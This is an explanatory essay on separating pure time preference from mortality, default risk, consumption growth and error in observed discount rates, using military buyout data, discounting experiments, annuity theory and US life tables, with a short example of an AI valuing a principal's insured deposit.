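# Separating pure time preference from mortality, risk and growth in observed discounting, and what an AI acting for a person should copy

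## What an observed discount rate contains

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year, and many would rather have it than $110 in a year. Economists describe such choices with a discount rate. Someone who finds $100 now and $110 in a year equally good has an *observed discount rate* of 10% a year. This is the rate implied by their choices, before any adjustment for mortality, risk or growth.

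An observed discount rate can reflect more than impatience. A person may prefer money sooner because they could die before a later payment comes, doubt that anyone will make it, expect to be richer by then and need it less, or got the arithmetic wrong. *Pure time preference*, written ρ (rho), means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, with its size, certainty and usefulness held fixed. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) make the same distinction in their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility (roughly, well-being) to delayed utility.

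### A cheque or an annuity

After the Berlin Wall fell, the US Department of Defense set out to cut its active force from about 1.9 million people to 1.5 million. From 1992, mid-career members who agreed to leave could choose between an annuity and a lump sum. The annuity paid 2.5% of annual basic pay for each year served, and it made that payment yearly for twice as many years as the person had served. The lump sum equaled six of those yearly payments. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, used the choices of more than 65,000 leavers to estimate discount rates. Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, reexamined the same figures when the department needed a rate for a new pension scheme.

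An enlisted member at grade E-5 with nine years of service could take $22,283 immediately or $3,714 a year for eighteen years, a total of $66,852. The annuity is worth $39,972 today at a discount rate of 7%, $33,506 at 10% and $21,447 at 20%. At the break-even rate of 18.9%, it is worth the same as the lump sum, so a person whose own rate is higher should take the lump sum. Across the ranks and lengths of service that Horowitz and colleagues list, break-even rates ran from 17.5% to 19.8% before tax and were higher after tax. The market interest rate was about 7%.

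About half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the cheque, even though it looks like a bad deal on those terms. The share who took it was 94.8% among E-5s with nine years of service and 29.8% among O-4 officers with fifteen years. The government saved $1.7 billion.

The choices made by nine in ten enlisted soldiers show that most of them valued the later dollars at less than the break-even rate implied, but don't establish that they were extraordinarily impatient. How much less they valued those dollars is uncertain, since a yes or no to one offer only shows whether a person's discount rate is above or below the break-even rate. Warner and Pleeter estimated the average rate for enlisted soldiers at 35.4% under one assumption about how rates vary across people and 53.6% under another. Why the soldiers valued the later dollars less is a separate question, and the terms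 of the offer are quite relevant to it.

The annuity was not indexed to prices, so with inflation at about 3% a year, roughly three percentage points of any discount rate estimated from these choices reflect inflation rather than anything about the person. Members who chose the annuity also risked not being paid. Under the United States Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the annuity depended on the availability of appropriations, and until Congress amended the law in 1998 it ran only for as long as the member served in a reserve component. Asch and Warner (2002) note in *The Effect of Voluntary Financial Incentives on Separation Rates* that both options required reserve service, but someone who had taken the cheque already had the money. Members could name beneficiaries to receive the remaining payments, so the risk of death would lower the annuity's value only for people who cared less about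 money their heirs would spend than about money they would spend themselves.

The programme also arrived suddenly, in a recession, when people about to lose a salary needed something to live on. Horowitz and colleagues put much weight on this timing and support their view with a comparison. Between 2001 and 2007, members in their fifteenth year of service could take a $30,000 bonus with a reduced pension, or keep the full pension. Their choices implied average discount rates, net of inflation, of only 4.3% for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel. American soldiers are unlikely to have become several times more patient in a decade. Those who stay fifteen years are probably more patient to begin with, but in a 2004 survey of service members, those planning a twenty-year career typically had rates only 2 or 3 percentage points below those planning to leave earlier, which is too little to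 account for the gap.

### Weights, rates and hazards

A *discount function* D(t) gives the weight placed on a reward delayed by t, with D(0) = 1. The *discount rate*, −D′(t)/D(t), is the proportional rate at which that weight falls as the delay grows. Under *exponential discounting* the rate is a constant r, so D(t) = e^(−rt). Under *hyperbolic discounting* the rate falls as the delay lengthens. A common form is D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the discount rate at zero delay.

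The hyperbolic pattern is easy to produce. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A closely related pattern, *present bias*, is extra weight on what happens immediately, beyond what a constant rate would give. The usual model multiplies the value of everything later by a fraction β, then discounts exponentially as before.

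A *hazard rate* h is the yearly chance that an event such as death or default happens, given that it has not happened yet. The *survival function* is the probability that the event has not happened by a given date, and with a constant hazard it is e^(−ht). At a hazard of 3% a year, a promise has a 74% chance of still being good after ten years. Exponential discounting at 3% follows the same curve, so a perfectly patient person who faces that hazard will make the same choices as someone who faces no hazard but discounts at 3% out of impatience. Menahem Yaari worked this out for uncertain lifetimes in 1965.

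A discount rate on money also differs from a discount rate on utility. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, which economists call *diminishing marginal utility*. They measure it with η (eta), the percentage fall in the worth of an extra dollar when consumption rises by one per cent. A person who expects their consumption to grow at a yearly rate g will therefore discount future dollars at the rate ηg, even if they care about their future self exactly as much as their present one and so discount utility at zero. Choices between dollars reveal the rate on money, whereas ρ is a rate on utility.

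Economists have long recognised these ingredients. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae listed the uncertainty of life, which he thought reduced saving ("Sailors and soldiers are prodigals"), among the influences on saving, along with the pull of immediate pleasure, self-restraint and the wish to leave something to one's heirs. Irving Fisher added projected wealth and other risks in 1930. Paul Samuelson combined all of these into a single discount rate in a five-page article in 1937, although he called the underlying assumption about behaviour "completely arbitrary". His model still spread, which Frederick and colleagues attribute mostly to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

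### The sum

Suppose a person consumes c₀ now and expects to consume c_t in t years. Someone offers them y dollars in t years in exchange for x dollars now. Both amounts are inflation-adjusted and small compared with the person's consumption.

Giving up x dollars costs them x · u′(c₀), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar to a person who already consumes c. The later payment would bring y · u′(c_t) if it were certain and if delay as such did not matter to them. Pure time preference multiplies that by e^(−ρt). The person also has to be alive, which has probability e^(−h_d·t), and the money has to arrive, which has probability e^(−h_n·t). Here h_d is the hazard of death and h_n the hazard of non-payment. The second covers *expropriation risk*: the chance that somebody steals, seizes or defaults on the reward, or simply never pays it. When the person is indifferent, the two sides are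 equal:

x · u′(c₀) = y · u′(c_t) · e^(−(ρ + h_d + h_n)t)

If η is constant, u′(c) is proportional to c^(−η). With consumption growing at rate g, the ratio u′(c_t)/u′(c₀) is then e^(−ηgt). Substituting and rearranging gives

y/x = e^((ρ + h_d + h_n + ηg)t)

The observed rate is the yearly growth that turns x into y, or ln(y/x)/t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and it remains only to add a term for mistakes, since a person who misjudges compound growth will ask for the wrong y:

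**observed rate ≈ ρ + hazard of death + hazard of non-payment + ηg + error**

The parts add up only under certain assumptions, some of them strong. One is that utility is additive, meaning that the value of a life's consumption is the sum of what each period contributes, and consumption in one period doesn't change the enjoyment of consumption in another. Samuelson doubted this, remarking that the wine he drank yesterday would affect his choice between wine and milk today. Habits violate the assumption, and so does the pleasure of looking forward to something.

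The hazards can be added only if they are independent. Suppose one sailor lends money to another on the same ship, and the only danger to either is a wreck, which has a 2% yearly chance. The lender's hazard of death and the hazard of non-payment are each 2%, but the total is 2%, not 4%, because the same wreck causes both. The derivation also treats a reward that arrives after death as worthless, which is false for anyone who cares about their heirs.

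Adding the components of a discount rate is accurate only when the rates are small, at least if they are stated as ordinary yearly percentages. The sum is exact with continuous compounding, but with yearly compounding the parts multiply, so components that add to 12% give about 12.7%. That difference is small enough to ignore, though at Thaler's 345% adding the rates is useless as an approximation.

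Horowitz and colleagues point out another complication. In the standard model, people who can borrow and save freely at the market rate adjust their consumption until their own discount rate on money equals the market rate. An impatient person borrows, spends more now and expects to have less later. The sum still holds for them because g has adjusted, so their choices about money reveal little beyond the interest rate.

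### Three ways to reach 12%

Suppose a person lending to a shaky firm has an observed discount rate of 12%. The yearly chance of default accounts for 4 points and the yearly chance of death for 1. They expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, which accounts for another 3 points when η is 1.5. The remaining 4 points are pure time preference. The table compares this lender with two other invented people who would give identical answers to any question about sooner and later money.

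| Part (% a year) | Lender to a shaky firm | Trainee surgeon | Worker near retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of death | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hazard of non-payment | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Growth, ηg | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1.5 × (−2) = −3 |
| Remainder: ρ plus error | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Observed rate | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Assuming no errors, the surgeon has no pure time preference and simply expects to be much better off. The worker expects to be poorer, which is a reason to want money *later*, so the remainder must be 13 points to bring the rate up to 12%. Subtracting only the hazards would give a remainder of 10 points.

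Even the lender's 4% is only what remains after subtracting three guesses, so it mixes ρ with error. If η were 3 instead of 1.5, growth would account for 6 points and the remainder would be 1%. One observed rate cannot determine five unknowns. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, which concerns whether the available data, even in unlimited quantity, could determine a value. Outside evidence can help with some of the unknowns, such as mortality tables for h_d, or experiments that measure attitudes to risk and time together for η.

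### How much there is to explain

Twelve per cent is low compared with typical experimental estimates. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 studies. They ranged from −40% to 1,370% a year, with a mean of 80% and a median of 37%.

Some of that 80% probably comes from selective publication. A noisy experiment will sometimes produce a negative discount rate and sometimes an enormous one. Researchers tend to discard the negative result as nonsense but keep the enormous one, which looks merely high. Matousek and colleagues found that less precise estimates run higher, as they would if publication were selective. When they kept only estimates with adequate statistical power, the mean fell to 33%. Three other corrections gave figures between 15% and 28%. Matousek and colleagues concede that the pattern could have other causes, because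 many experiments never offer a choice that could reveal a negative rate, and designs that concentrate on low rates will measure those more precisely. The 33% figure is therefore uncertain, though still high.

Macroeconomic models use a rate closer to 5%. Among the studies of lifetime saving that Frederick and colleagues review, one puts the rate at 4.0–4.5% and another at 5–14%. These rates are not quite comparable with the 33%, because the models typically account for income growth separately, so their rate is closer to ρ, whereas most experiments report a rate on money. But this explains only part of the gap. Compounded continuously, 33% is about 28.5%. Subtracting 5 points for ρ, and the lender's 1 point for death and 3 for growth, leaves nearly 20 points. For non-payment to explain the rest, participants would have to believe that the experimenter had about an 18% chance of defaulting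 each year. Some may distrust experimenters, but hardly that much. Error and present bias presumably explain much of the remainder, unless people's pure time preference is far higher than their saving suggests.

The estimates also vary with things that should not affect ρ, so the experiments are not measuring one fixed trait. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money, and that rates were higher in the laboratory than in the field.

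These distinctions matter when an AI makes such choices for a person, its *principal*. Suppose it has learned from the lender's past behaviour that they discount at 12%, and it now manages a government-insured deposit that will pay them $1,000 in ten years. At 12% the deposit is worth $301 today, so the AI would sell it for $350. But 4 of the 12 points covered the risk that the firm would default, which the insured deposit doesn't carry. At 8% the deposit is worth $449, and the lender would have refused the sale. Any discount for the hazard of death should depend on whether the lender will be alive to spend the money, not on whether the AI will still be running. The AI would also have to know how much of the last 4 points is a wish to have things sooner, which it might owe the lender some respect for, and how much is a compounding error the lender would want it to correct.

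## Expected growth and diminishing marginal utility

Diminishing marginal utility can raise an observed discount rate in two ways, and each needs a different correction. First, an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer, so those who expect to be richer later discount future payments more. The term ηg captures this effect. Second, people spend the last dollars of a large payment on less useful things than the first, so $121 is worth less than 1.21 times as much as $100, even to someone whose income never changes.

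### The Ramsey rule

The growth term comes from Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive his rule by following a single unit of consumption. Suppose a person gives up a dollar today, invests it at a real return r and spends the proceeds later. While they wait, the investment grows at rate r, but each dollar of it loses usefulness at rate ηg because their consumption is rising. If r − ηg is higher than ρ, they gain by saving another dollar, and if it is lower, they gain by spending one. Someone who has already saved the right amount can't gain either way, so (leaving out the hazards)

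r = ρ + ηg

At a real return of 5%, a person with η = 2 and ρ = 1% will let their consumption grow by 2% a year. If ρ were 3%, they would spend more now, and their consumption would grow by only 1% a year. Their discount rate on money is 5% in both cases, so people with free access to credit reveal little about ρ when they choose between sums of money.

Estimating ρ therefore requires values for η and g. The value of g is the growth the person expects, which may be unusual (a saver who expects AI-driven abundance would have a very large g). Growth added 3 percentage points to the rate of the lender to a shaky firm. That would be a large part of an observed rate of 5%, but it is a small part of the rates of 30% or more that are common in experiments. The size of the prize can affect those rates more than growth does.

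### The size of the prize

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of what they spend, they have no other income, and they find $100 now and $121 in a year equally good. Their discount rate on money is 21%. But the square roots of 100 and 121 are 10 and 11, so they find 10 units of utility now as good as 11 in a year, and their discount rate on utility is only 10%.

Coller, Harrison and Rutström (2010) point out in *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior* that, unless utility is linear, the discount rate that equates two sums of money differs from the rate that equates their utilities. They report an η of roughly 0.5, which corresponds to square-root utility, from American laboratory experiments on risk. With continuous compounding and no other income, the rate on utility is (1 − η) times the rate on money. This correction scales the observed rate down, whereas the correction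 for growth subtracts a fixed number of percentage points.

The result depends heavily on assuming no other income. If the same person had $25 of other money to spend alongside the prize, their answer would imply a discount rate on utility of 14.6%. With $10,000, it would imply 20.9%, because the utility curve is almost straight over a range as short as $121. The right correction therefore depends on what else the person is spending when they spend the prize, which experimenters seldom observe.

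### Lotteries and delays in Denmark

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, gave 253 Danish adults two kinds of task. In the lottery tasks, each person worked down a list of choices between a safer lottery, with two similar prizes, and a riskier one, with a large prize and a small one. The chance of the higher prize rose by ten percentage points with each row, which made the riskier lottery more attractive. The row at which a person switches to the riskier lottery shows how much they dislike risk. In expected utility theory, that dislike comes only from the curvature of utility, so the switching row also gives an estimate of η.

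In the delay tasks, the same people chose between a sum in one month and a larger sum later, with the implied interest rate rising down the list. If the early payment had been available the same day, present bias and doubts about the experimenters' promises would both have favoured it. Delaying it by a month made those influences affect the two options more equally.

Andersen and colleagues then found the values of η and the discount rate that together made all the choices most likely. When they assumed linear utility, the discount rate was 25.2%. When they estimated the curvature from the lottery choices, η was about 0.74 and the discount rate fell to 10.1%.

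A hypothetical choice reproduces the fall in the discount rate. Someone who is indifferent between 3,000 kroner and 3,756 kroner a year later discounts money at 25.2% a year. Andersen and colleagues assumed that people add a prize to 118 kroner of other consumption, the average Dane's daily spending. On that assumption, and with η = 0.74, the later prize adds 10.1% more utility than the earlier one, so the person discounts utility at 10.1% a year.

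The 10.1% rate assumes that the person spends the whole prize in a day. If they would spread it over thirty days, each with its own 118 kroner of ordinary spending, the same η gives a rate of 19.6%, and nearly two-thirds of the correction disappears. Some of the correction might be restored, because if people also spread out their lottery winnings, they must have a higher η to be as cautious as these Danes were. But their choices alone can't confirm how quickly they would spend the money.

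### Dividing a budget between two dates

A list of either-or choices also doesn't let people take some money on each date, which someone with curved utility may want to do. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, let students divide the money instead. In each decision, a student allocated 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment, and tokens were usually worth more in the later one.

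The division reveals curvature because people with nearly linear utility chase the better deal, while people with strongly curved utility keep the two payments similar. With power utility and no background spending, the best division satisfies

ln(sooner payment / later payment) = (ρk − ln(1 + R)) / η

where k is the delay in years and R is the extra return for waiting. The response to R identifies η, and the response to the delay then identifies ρ. Suppose waiting ten weeks earns 11% and the person discounts utility at 30% a year. With η = 0.08 they will make the later payment twice the earlier one. With the Danish figure of 0.74 they will make the earlier payment 93% of the later one.

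Andreoni and Sprenger gave 97 students in San Diego 45 such budgets, with delays of five to fourteen weeks. To make the two dates alike, they sent every payment, even those due the same day, to the student's dormitory mailbox as a personal cheque from Andreoni. Each student received $5 on each date whatever they chose. Students also got Andreoni's business card and an invitation to complain if a cheque failed to arrive. In a separate survey, 97% of respondents trusted that they would receive the money.

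The average discount rate was between 25% and 35% across specifications. The main estimate of η was only 0.08, and the estimates showed no present bias.

In *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2013) object that about 70% of the answers put every token on one date. The theories under test imply that a person will either always do this or always divide the tokens, so a model fitted to the average division may describe hardly anyone. Of the 97 students, 36 never divided their tokens. Andreoni and Sprenger can reply that mild curvature does produce extreme answers once people have some other spending money. They also ran estimates that treat an all-or-nothing answer as a case where the student reached the limit of the allowed choices, and got discount rates between 25% and 34%.

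*On Measuring Time Preferences* compares convex budgets with the paired lottery and delay lists. It finds that both methods do equally well on the choices used to fit them, but convex budgets predict new choices significantly better. This is a good reason to use convex budgets for forecasting, but weaker evidence that they separate η from ρ correctly, because a model can predict well even if its estimates partly mix the two.

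### Cancelling utility

The direct method measures discounting without estimating utility. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, had interviewers visit 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region and ask them to imagine a 20% rise in purchasing power. They could have the rise from now until some date, or from that date until twenty years from now. The interviewer's computer adjusted the date until the person found the two options equally good.

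Let H be the utility of the higher level, L the utility of the ordinary level, and w the share of the twenty years' total weight that falls before the date. The first option is worth wH + (1 − w)L and the second is worth wL + (1 − w)H. The two are equal only if w = ½, whatever H and L are. The date therefore splits the twenty years into two parts that matter equally to the person, and repeating the procedure within each part traces out the discount function.

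Someone who doesn't discount will divide the next twenty years into two equally valued periods at the ten-year mark. At a rate of 6.5%, the dividing date is about seven years away. At 30%, they would care as much about the first two years and a few months as about all the rest, and few people seem to feel that way. The median rate was 6.5% for money and 2.2% for health, where the benefit was relief from mild back pain. About 30% of people had negative rates for money, and 44% had them for health.

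In principle, the method also accounts for expected growth, because Attema and colleagues defined the ordinary level as the person's current purchasing power and told people to imagine it in every year. They suggest that people discount money more than health partly because incomes grow faster than health does. But growth can explain the gap only if people didn't accept the premise that their purchasing power would stay the same, and then the 6.5% still includes some of ηg. It includes the hazard of death in either case.

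Other features of the method probably lower the estimates. The choices were hypothetical, although studies comparing real and hypothetical choices have reached mixed conclusions. The method also assumes that the value of one year doesn't depend on the years around it, but people often prefer a sequence that improves. Someone who wants to save the best for last will appear to have a low or negative discount rate. In an earlier test, the assumption that years are valued independently held for 80% of participants.

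Attema and colleagues point out that conventional questions have the opposite fault. A person with a 5% rate should value $250 now and $262.50 in a year equally, but many people consider the extra $12.50 negligible and the year a real wait, so they ask for much more.

### Why the estimates disagree

After accounting for the curvature of utility, the three methods give discount rates on money of about 10%, 30% and 6.5%. Some of the spread must come from differences in the people and the delays. The participants included American first- and second-year students choosing over a few weeks and middle-aged Parisians thinking about the next twenty years, and measured rates tend to fall as delays lengthen.

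The Danish and Californian results also differ partly because the studies assumed different amounts of background spending. Andreoni and Sprenger show that their estimates change sharply with this amount. When they assumed none, their students' choices gave η = 0.10 and a discount rate of 37%. With the $7.05 a day that the students reported spending, the figures were 0.29 and 25%. With $25 a day, about what Andersen and colleagues had assumed, they were 0.76 and 15%, not far from the Danish 0.74 and 10%.

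A student who takes $20 now and nothing later looks indifferent to smoothing if the prize is all they have. But if they already have $200 on each date, taking the $20 now leaves them with $220 now and $200 later, which even someone with strongly curved utility might accept. The match with Denmark isn't conclusive, because the 15% rate has a standard error just as large, the model fits worse with more background spending, and the estimates that treat extreme answers as limits give η = 0.29 and a rate of 26% at the same $25.

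The choice of η matters at least as much for the growth term. With consumption growing at 2% a year, ηg is 0.2 points if η is 0.08 and 1.5 points if it is 0.74. An estimate of η that treats a small prize as the person's entire budget is a poor guide to ηg, which depends on how the value of a dollar changes as the person's total consumption rises.

### Whether lotteries measure the right curvature

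Andersen and colleagues assume that the utility curvature measured from people's choices between lotteries also governs their choices over time. Expected utility theory, combined with ordinary discounting, requires this. But the assumption is not obviously true, because disliking a gamble and disliking an uneven income over time are different attitudes, and economists have had models that separate them since at least the 1970s.

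The San Diego students also completed lottery tasks and ordinary delay lists, so curvature measured from lotteries can be compared directly with curvature measured from convex budgets. The students' median discount rate was 137% from the delay lists alone, assuming linear utility. Correcting for lottery curvature lowered it to 33%, close to the figure from convex budgets. Across individuals, however, the correlation between curvature in lotteries and curvature over time was indistinguishable from zero (0.066). Lottery curvature also failed to predict whose delay-list answers most overstated their discount rate (a correlation of −0.09), whereas curvature from the convex budgets predicted it well (−0.74). The −0.74 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the overstatement and the curvature both come partly from the same estimates. Still, the lottery correction plainly didn't work for individuals,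 even if it gave a sensible median.

A second experiment, reported in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012), tested the premise by adding risk to the payments. Eighty students divided tokens between two dates, sometimes knowing that both payments would arrive and sometimes that each had an independent 50% chance of arriving. Halving both probabilities halves the value of a token on either date, so the theory predicts the same division in both cases. Yet 85% of the students violated this prediction, and they did so in more than 80% of their opportunities. Andreoni and Sprenger suspect that the cause is a special preference for certainty, known as the certainty effect.

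Part of this result comes from the design. Cheung (2015), in *Comment on Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found that the effect disappeared when people chose from a list instead of dividing a budget, and halved when a single lottery decided both payments. Hedging would explain much of this pattern. With two independent draws, a student who puts everything on one date has a 50% chance of getting nothing, while one who divides the tokens has a 25% chance. A list offers no way to hedge, and hedging is useless when one draw decides both payments. But half of the effect remained with a single draw, so hedging is not the whole explanation.

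The Danish correction is in the right direction, because if the marginal utility of a prize diminishes at all, the discount rate on money overstates the rate on utility. The size of the correction is much less certain, and a lottery seems nearly useless for estimating it for a particular person.

### People who can borrow

All the experiments with real money face another objection. Someone who can borrow at 10% should accept an experimenter's offer of 50% for waiting, however impatient they are, and borrow if they want to spend now. If the offer is less than their savings account pays, they should take the early payment and save it. If people reasoned this way, their choices about money would reflect only the interest rates available outside the laboratory, and nobody with access to credit would divide a budget between two dates.

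People don't behave this way, according to the evidence Andreoni and Sprenger assemble. Measured rates don't cluster around market rates, and explaining the opportunity to participants makes them only slightly more patient. In about 30% of the answers in the convex-budget experiment, participants split the money between the dates, and students with credit cards or bank accounts did so about as often as students without. Most participants apparently treat the experimenter's money as separate from the rest of their finances.

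This answers the objection as a prediction about behaviour, but it makes it harder to decide what background spending to assume. Someone who thinks of the prize separately from their other money may not be adding it to a day's or a month's consumption, and the utility function that fits their choices may have little to do with how they value consumption as a whole.

### Near subsistence

Poor people often appear more impatient than rich people. Some of that could come from diminishing marginal utility, with no difference in ρ. The *Stone–Geary utility function* shows how. It measures utility from consumption above a subsistence level c̄, which one can think of as food, rent and anything else a person can't do without:

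u(c) = (c − c̄)^(1−η) / (1 − η)

An extra dollar is then worth (c − c̄)^(−η), which becomes enormous as consumption approaches the floor. In the Ramsey rule, Tannira and Bettencourt show, this multiplies the growth term by c/(c − c̄):

r = ρ + η · c/(c − c̄) · g

People with the same pure time preference can have different discount rates on money. With a consumption floor of $10,000 a year, ρ = 2%, η = 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 4.2% for a person who consumes $100,000 a year, 14% for one who consumes $12,000 and 44% for one who consumes $10,500.

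A temporary shortage has an even larger effect. Suppose a worker with no pure time preference has $10,500 this year and expects $12,000 next year. Their income above the floor will rise from $500 to $2,000, so with η = 1 a dollar is worth four times as much to them now as it will be then. They would turn down $3.90 next year for $1 today, an apparent discount rate of almost 300%. Without the floor, the same rise in income would produce a rate of 14%. The soldiers who took the lump sum may have been in a similar position.

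Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that standard methods would give a person near subsistence a very high discount rate. That is right if the person expects their income to rise, but the growth term is zero if they expect it to stay the same. A worker with no pure time preference who expects $10,500 every year would rather receive a gift of $101 next year than $100 now. But the same worker would find it very hard to save, because giving up $400 this year would leave them only $100 above the subsistence floor, and they would need an extra $2,000 next year to make up for it. They would therefore seem very impatient to a bank that offered them a savings account, even though they would seem patient in an experiment that offered prizes.

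In an experiment in Paris, Attema and colleagues found no relation between low income and discounting. Earlier work cited by Andreoni and Sprenger found that credit constraints, measured from people's credit reports, were generally unrelated to their answers on delay lists. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of cash drives most measured impatience. They are compatible with the Stone–Geary account if participants expected to stay about as poor as they were, or if few were close to the subsistence level. Only 17% of the Paris sample reported a monthly income below €1,500, and how close that is to subsistence depends on how much goes on rent and debts.

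## The chance of dying first

People also discount later rewards because they may not live to enjoy them. Economists usually account for this by adding the hazard of death to ρ, a rule from Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). The rule depends on an assumption about how people feel about a short life, and it doesn't specify whose estimate of the hazard to use.

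### Weighting utility by survival

Suppose a person will live for exactly T more years and consume c(t) at time t. In Yaari's model, the value of that life is the sum of the utility of each moment, discounted for pure time preference:

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

The person doesn't know T, so they average over all the dates on which they might die. The utility they plan for the tenth year counts only if they live that long. As Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, shows, averaging therefore multiplies the utility of each moment by the survival function s(t), the chance of being alive to enjoy it:

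expected utility = ∫₀^∞ s(t) e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

The weight on utility at time t is s(t)e^(−ρt), which falls at the rate h(t) + ρ, where h(t) is the hazard of death at that time.

Although death is a risk, attitudes to risk don't affect this result. In Yaari's model, a cautious person and a reckless one discount utility at the same rate if they have the same ρ and hazard.

### Annuities

According to Milevsky's *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari was a doctoral candidate at Stanford when he became the first economist to put annuities into the standard model of lifetime saving. A life annuity pays only while its owner is alive, so the insurer can pay the survivors out of the savings of those who died.

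An 80-year-old American man has a 5.6% chance of dying within a year. If he puts $1,000 in a savings account at 3%, it will hold $1,030 in a year whether or not he is alive. An insurer that takes $1,000 from each of many such men will also have $1,030 for each of them, but only 94.4% of them will be alive to collect it. At a fair price, it can pay each survivor $1,091. If he lives, the man earns about 9%, which is roughly the interest rate plus his chance of dying.

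With only a savings account, the Ramsey rule for someone who might die is r = ρ + h + ηg. Fair annuities raise the return on the left-hand side from r to r + h, so the hazard cancels and the rule is again r = ρ + ηg. If the man has a ρ of 1% and an η of 2, his consumption should fall by about 1.9% a year with only the savings account but rise by 1% a year with fair annuities. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) sets up a case in which interest and pure time preference are both zero and people can buy annuities and life insurance at fair prices. Under the rule, they should then consume the same amount every year, however likely they are to die.

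The hazard cancels in his saving decision, but it may still affect his choices between sooner and later payments. Suppose someone offers him a payment next year, made only if he is alive, in exchange for $1,000 now. He should ask for $1,091, since an insurer would give him that much on the same terms. If the payment would go to his estate when he dies, $1,030 is enough, because he could borrow $1,000 today and the payment would cover the debt whether or not he survives. His observed discount rate is about 9% for the first offer and 3% for the second, and neither rate measures his ρ.

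In practice, few people turn their savings into annuities, and prices are not quite fair because insurers have costs to cover. The hazard should therefore affect how most old people spend, though less for those who already have a pension for life.

### Heirs and extinction

A common explanation for the small demand for annuities is that people want to leave money to their heirs. This also changes the discount rate. Suppose a person values a dollar that reaches their heirs at a fraction v of a dollar they would spend themselves. A payment in t years then has the weight

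e^(−ρt) [s(t) + v(1 − s(t))]

At short delays, the discount rate is ρ + (1 − v)h. It includes the full hazard h if the person cares nothing for their heirs (v = 0), and falls to ρ if they care about their heirs' spending as much as their own (v = 1).

For anyone in between, the rate falls as the delay lengthens, even if the hazard is constant, because a payment in the distant future will probably go to the heirs. With a hazard of 6% and v = ½, mortality adds 3 percentage points to the rate at first but only 1.4 points at a delay of twenty years. An observer who overlooked the heirs might mistake this decline for hyperbolic discounting.

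In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) extend the argument to a line of descendants, which they call a dynasty, and distinguish a person's own death from the extinction of humanity. Each year, a person dies individually with probability m, and everyone dies with probability M. To isolate these risks, Growiec and Prettner leave out every other reason for discounting, including ρ.

A selfish person gives utility in t years the weight (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t, so their discount rate is approximately m + M. It makes no difference to them whether they die alone or along with everybody else.

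Someone who cares about all their descendants as much as themselves adds up the utility of the whole dynasty. If each member has b children a year on average, the dynasty grows by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year until extinction, and the discount rate is approximately m + M − b. When births replace deaths, the rate is approximately M. With m and b both at 1% and M at 0.1%, a selfish person discounts at 1.1% and someone who cares about the whole dynasty discounts at 0.1%.

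Births hedge against individual death because someone else will be there to enjoy what the dead person can't, but they don't hedge against extinction, which would kill the descendants too. Annuities don't either, since the insurer would have no survivors to pay.

The protection births provide depends on how much descendants count. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a child counts for about half because it carries half of a parent's genes. If births count for half in the example above, the rate is 0.6%. Natural selection may have favoured some impatience of this kind, and if so, people inherited it from ancestors who faced different hazards.

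The paradox in the title is that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. If a dynasty of constant size enjoys one unit of utility a year, its expected total utility is about 1/M, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. Cutting M from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 units, whereas cutting it from 1% to 0.9% adds only 11. But extinction risk affects people's discounting only if they believe in it, and Growiec and Prettner think many people dismiss it because it has never happened.

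### The hazard at each age

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), the newest American life table, gives the chance of dying within a year as 0.07% at age 20, 0.13% at 30, 0.22% at 40 and 0.39% at 50. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives separate figures for men and women. The ten-year survival chances below follow from its counts of survivors.

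| Age | Dies within a year, men | Dies within a year, women | Survives ten years, men | Survives ten years, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.04% | 98% | 99% |
| 30 | 0.21% | 0.09% | 97% | 99% |
| 40 | 0.31% | 0.16% | 96% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.51% | 0.30% | 93% | 96% |
| 60 | 1.13% | 0.69% | 85% | 90% |
| 70 | 2.29% | 1.48% | 71% | 78% |
| 80 | 5.56% | 4.12% | 38% | 47% |
| 90 | 15.95% | 12.92% | 5% | 9% |

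Both tables use a single year's death rates, so if medicine improves, someone who is 30 today may face a lower risk of dying at 80 than the tables show.

For most adults, the hazard of death is far smaller than the discount rates that economists measure. In the example of the lender to a shaky firm, the 1 percentage point for death is about right for a man of 58 or a woman of 65. The hazard reaches 5% a year at age 79 for men and 82 for women. It matches Matousek and colleagues' corrected average discount rate of 33% only at about 95 for men and 97 for women. Most participants are much younger, and the delays are often short. The longest delay in the San Diego experiment was fourteen weeks, and a 20-year-old American's chance of dying in that time is about 1 in 5,000.

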